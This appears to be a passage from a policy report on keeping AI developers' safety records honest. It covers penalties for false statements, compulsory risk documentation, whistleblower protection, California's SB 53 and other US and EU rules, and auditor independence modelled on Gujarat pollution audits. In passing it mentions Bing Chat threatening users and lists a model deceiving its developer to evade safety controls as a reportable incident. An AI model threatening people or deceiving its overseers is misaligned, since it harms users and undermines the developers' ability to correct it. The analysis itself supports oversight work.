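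For an AI developer, the gain from a false record might be an on-time launch, and the penalty would include fines, lawsuits and lost customers. People also tell the truth for other reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI published their grader errors even though no outsider seems to have been close to finding them. The condition is useful mainly for finding places where a system relies on goodwill.

A developer that is fined heavily for admitting a grader error has more reason to hide the next one. Regulators should therefore punish a concealed error much more severely than one the developer reports promptly. Employees also need a reason to report errors, because a fine on the employer may mean little to an engineer whose bonus depends on the launch date. An employer could reward staff for finding errors in old records, much as the central fund paid auditors for accuracy.

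Penalties for lying don't prevent honest mistakes, and they can make ignorance more attractive. A manager who never looks at the grader inputs can't be caught lying about them. To prevent this, a rule could require the developer to search a random sample of grader inputs and record how it did so. The manager would then have to either do the search or lie about having done it.

### Documents that a court can demand

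In a lawsuit, each side can usually make the other hand over relevant documents, a process called "discovery". This gives a company a reason not to write down dangers it knows about. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes published legal advice that warns companies about this. In the advice's example, an engineer e-mails a supervisor about a possible design fault, and the e-mail later helps somebody sue the company. The paper also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case over a car's fuel tank, as a precedent for companies losing partly because of risks they had discussed internally.

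Casper and colleagues argue that governments can reverse this incentive by making the documents compulsory. If every developer has to write a risk assessment, leaving out a known danger is a violation. Including it creates a document that a court or the public may later read, which gives the developer a strong reason to address the danger. Nine of the 15 rules they propose require developers to document things such as risk assessments, security measures, computing use and shutdown procedures. Authorities would see the full documents, and the public would see redacted versions.

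They would also let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. If one developer has recorded searching its grader inputs after every training run and another has not, the second would find it hard to argue after an accident that nobody could have been expected to search them. This would give developers a reason to keep up with the most careful company in the industry.

Without such rules, a developer can publish what suits it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the technical and organisational choices that led to them.

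The argument is persuasive about companies' incentives, but Casper and colleagues don't measure how often AI developers avoid writing things down. A compulsory risk assessment can also be so general that it creates no specific duties. Courts might still accept it as evidence of good practice, as Edelman and her colleagues argued courts did with employers' equal-opportunity offices.

Casper and colleagues consider the objection that documents could lead to stricter regulation later. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence is for. That is a good answer for the public, but the prospect of stricter regulation gives developers one more reason to write as little as the rule allows. The rule therefore has to specify what the document must contain.

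### Employees who know that a record is false

Employees who report false records make detection more likely, even if nobody inspects the company. If ten people know that a statement in a system card is false, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If legal protection doubles each person's chance to 10%, the total rises to about 65%. When only two people know, the same protection raises the chance of a report from about 10% to 19%. Whistleblowers are therefore a better safeguard against a lie that takes many people to maintain than against one that two managers can keep to themselves. But people don't decide independently, and each may wait for someone else to speak first.

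California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, bans retaliation against "covered employees" who report serious risks and requires an anonymous process for reporting them. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, once an employee shows that a violation is more likely than not, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct. Courts may also make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

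SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who writes ordinary reward code might not qualify, even though she may be the first to see that the model's reasoning is reaching a grader. Other California laws may still protect her, since SB 53 does not replace them. Casper and colleagues would also offer whistleblowers incentives to come forward, but no law can help anyone report an error that nobody at the company has noticed.

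### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report with each new model.

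The law requires the framework to cover ten topics, including the use of outsiders to assess risks, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. Each company decides what its framework promises. A company breaks the law if it promises to test every model for a particular danger and then skips a test, but a promise to "consider appropriate testing" commits it to very little. Making promises binding therefore gives developers a reason to keep them vague, and Stelling and colleagues had already found few measurable thresholds in the frameworks of 2025.

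National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists what counts as a critical safety incident, including unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Developers must report these incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The list probably doesn't cover the false murder tip to Philadelphia police, and it certainly doesn't cover a grader error.

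Mondaq advises company lawyers to settle what "discover" means, because the law doesn't define the term. The definition matters because the deadline doesn't speed up discovery, which was the main delay with the false police tip. A developer that searches its logs less often will discover less and have less to report.

Opinions differ on how well SB 53 checks what developers write. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes an approach in which government trusts companies to design their own safeguards but has the power to verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to start with a news story, a whistleblower or the Attorney General's suspicions.

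ARI describes the current law more accurately. California receives incident reports and can sue, but the law doesn't require anyone to compare a developer's logs with what it published. ZwillGen notes that SB 53 dropped the annual outside audits and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents that were in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

The Carnegie report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. It also treats the level of detail in frameworks as something the state has yet to decide. Its writers are well informed but not all disinterested, since one has since joined Anthropic and another now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

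### How the other rules compare

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against their 15 proposals and gave the United States full credit only for having a government AI institute. State laws have since added requirements for developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires them to publish frameworks and report incidents to state officials, like California's SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the New York law as deliberately harmonised with SB 53, so a developer can largely prepare for both at once.

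Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law also sets rules for auditors' access and for retaining and publishing the results. Of the three state laws on frontier developers, it is the only one that clearly requires someone outside the company to look at the records regularly.

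The EU AI Act covers many more kinds of system. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Separate rules in the Act already require providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it and report serious incidents.

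The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would replace the state rules with what the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of its sponsors, calls a uniform national standard. It would use the same 10^26 threshold as California, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. In September the bill was still in committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

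President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary one-page agreement, on September 29, 2026. Each company commits to internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that follows up on the findings. The accord sets no qualifications or independence standards for the auditor and does not require anyone to publish the results, according to the National Law Review. It suggests that the commitments might become law.

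| Rule | What developers must record | Who can read it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | The public reads frameworks and model reports; the state receives the rest | No routine check; the Attorney General can sue |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework and serious incidents | The public reads frameworks; the state receives incident reports | The state, on much the same model as California |
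| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Safety framework, model reports, summaries of risk assessments | The public, with separate rules on access to audit results | An independent auditor, every year |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Automatic logs and technical documentation | Authorities | The provider in most cases, an outside body in some |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | Technical documentation; for the riskiest models, evaluations and serious incidents | The AI Office | The AI Office |
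| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Model information, risk plans, serious incidents | The public reads the model information | Licensed verification organisations |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | No particular record | A board committee | An internal team and an outside auditor |

None of the American rules clearly requires a developer to keep the exact text its graders received. The EU's logging duty applies to high-risk systems in operation, not to training runs. A developer could therefore comply with most of the rules in the table and still have no record showing whether a grader read the reasoning.

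### What a false statement costs

Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a materially false statement about its compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Even the smallest such developer takes in more than that in a day. If the chance of detection were 10%, the maximum fine would deter only lies worth less than $100,000 to the developer. A week's delay to a major launch would probably cost far more. A court might count several violations, and the damage to a company's reputation could well exceed the fine, but the fine alone is too small to deter a false statement that matters commercially.

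A penalty that grows with the company avoids this problem. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for giving authorities incorrect information. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the Californian maximum for a single violation. SB 1047 would also have scaled its penalties, but to the cost of the computing.

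The condition also depends on the chance of detection, which maximum fines don't measure. News outlets do not seem to have reported any penalty under SB 53 by December 2026. That is weak evidence that there have been none, since the law is less than a year old and an investigation could be under way in private. But until a case becomes public, a developer deciding whether to admit an error has little reason to think the state would find out. The other rules don't show how likely detection is either, because the New York law and the EU's high-risk duties have yet to take effect, the FRONTIER Act is a bill, and the White House Accord has no penalties.

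### Who audits the auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws on auditors of AI developers, SB 813 and AB 1405. From January 1, 2029, anyone who audits an AI developer's compliance with state law must register with the state. Auditors may also apply for a government credential as Independent Verification Organizations. Governor Newsom has since ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the laws do not require developers to have an audit, but an audit can reduce a developer's legal liability if its system causes harm.

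California's independence rules bar an auditor from having a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, from assessing its own earlier work, and from assigning anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the developer within the past 12 months. As Mondaq describes them, the rules have no counterpart to the random assignment, central payment, repeat checks or pay for accuracy that led auditors in Gujarat to pass fewer readings that broke the limit. Before those changes, auditors there passed about two-thirds of such readings, even though Gujarat already had qualifications, rotation and the threat of decertification. The Californian rules do require auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so the state could add repeat checks later.

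The FRONTIER Act relies on competition between verifiers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea, describes a market of licensed verifiers in which the government can revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". Auditors in Gujarat also competed and could lose their certification, but competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements. Whether a market rewards accuracy depends on what the customer wants, and a developer facing a launch date may want a quick pass.

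Revoking a licence after a failure also works slowly when failures are rare. If a careless verifier approves 20 models and one of them causes a disaster five years later, the government learns about the verifier too late. In Gujarat, by contrast, the typical repeat check came ten days after the audit. Fathom itself wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies fix gaps early.

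A regulator could try the Gujarat changes on AI audits. Large developers would pay into a common fund, a public office would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat a random fifth of the auditors' checks. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate audit costs $1 million or more, so the repeat checks might add $200,000 per audit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the Gujarat reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but nobody has a comparable estimate for AI.

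The second team would have an advantage over the engineers in Gujarat, because a plant's pollution can change between an audit and a repeat visit but the entries in a properly time-stamped grader log do not. If an auditor reports no reasoning in 200 grader inputs and the second team finds it in 16 of them, the auditor was careless or dishonest.

The small number of organisations is a bigger difficulty. The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, but there are only a few frontier developers and a few outside groups able to examine them. The developers chose METR and the other evaluators now working inside their companies. Even if evaluators were assigned at random, the list is so short that each developer would still have a good idea of which groups to stay on good terms with. Frequent rotation would also be difficult, because a new team might need months to learn a developer's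 training systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

Repeat checks also suit some questions much better than others. Two competent teams should agree on whether a grader's input contained reasoning, but they could disagree about whether a safety case is convincing even if both were careful. Paying auditors for accuracy on such judgment calls would mostly reward guessing what the second team will think.
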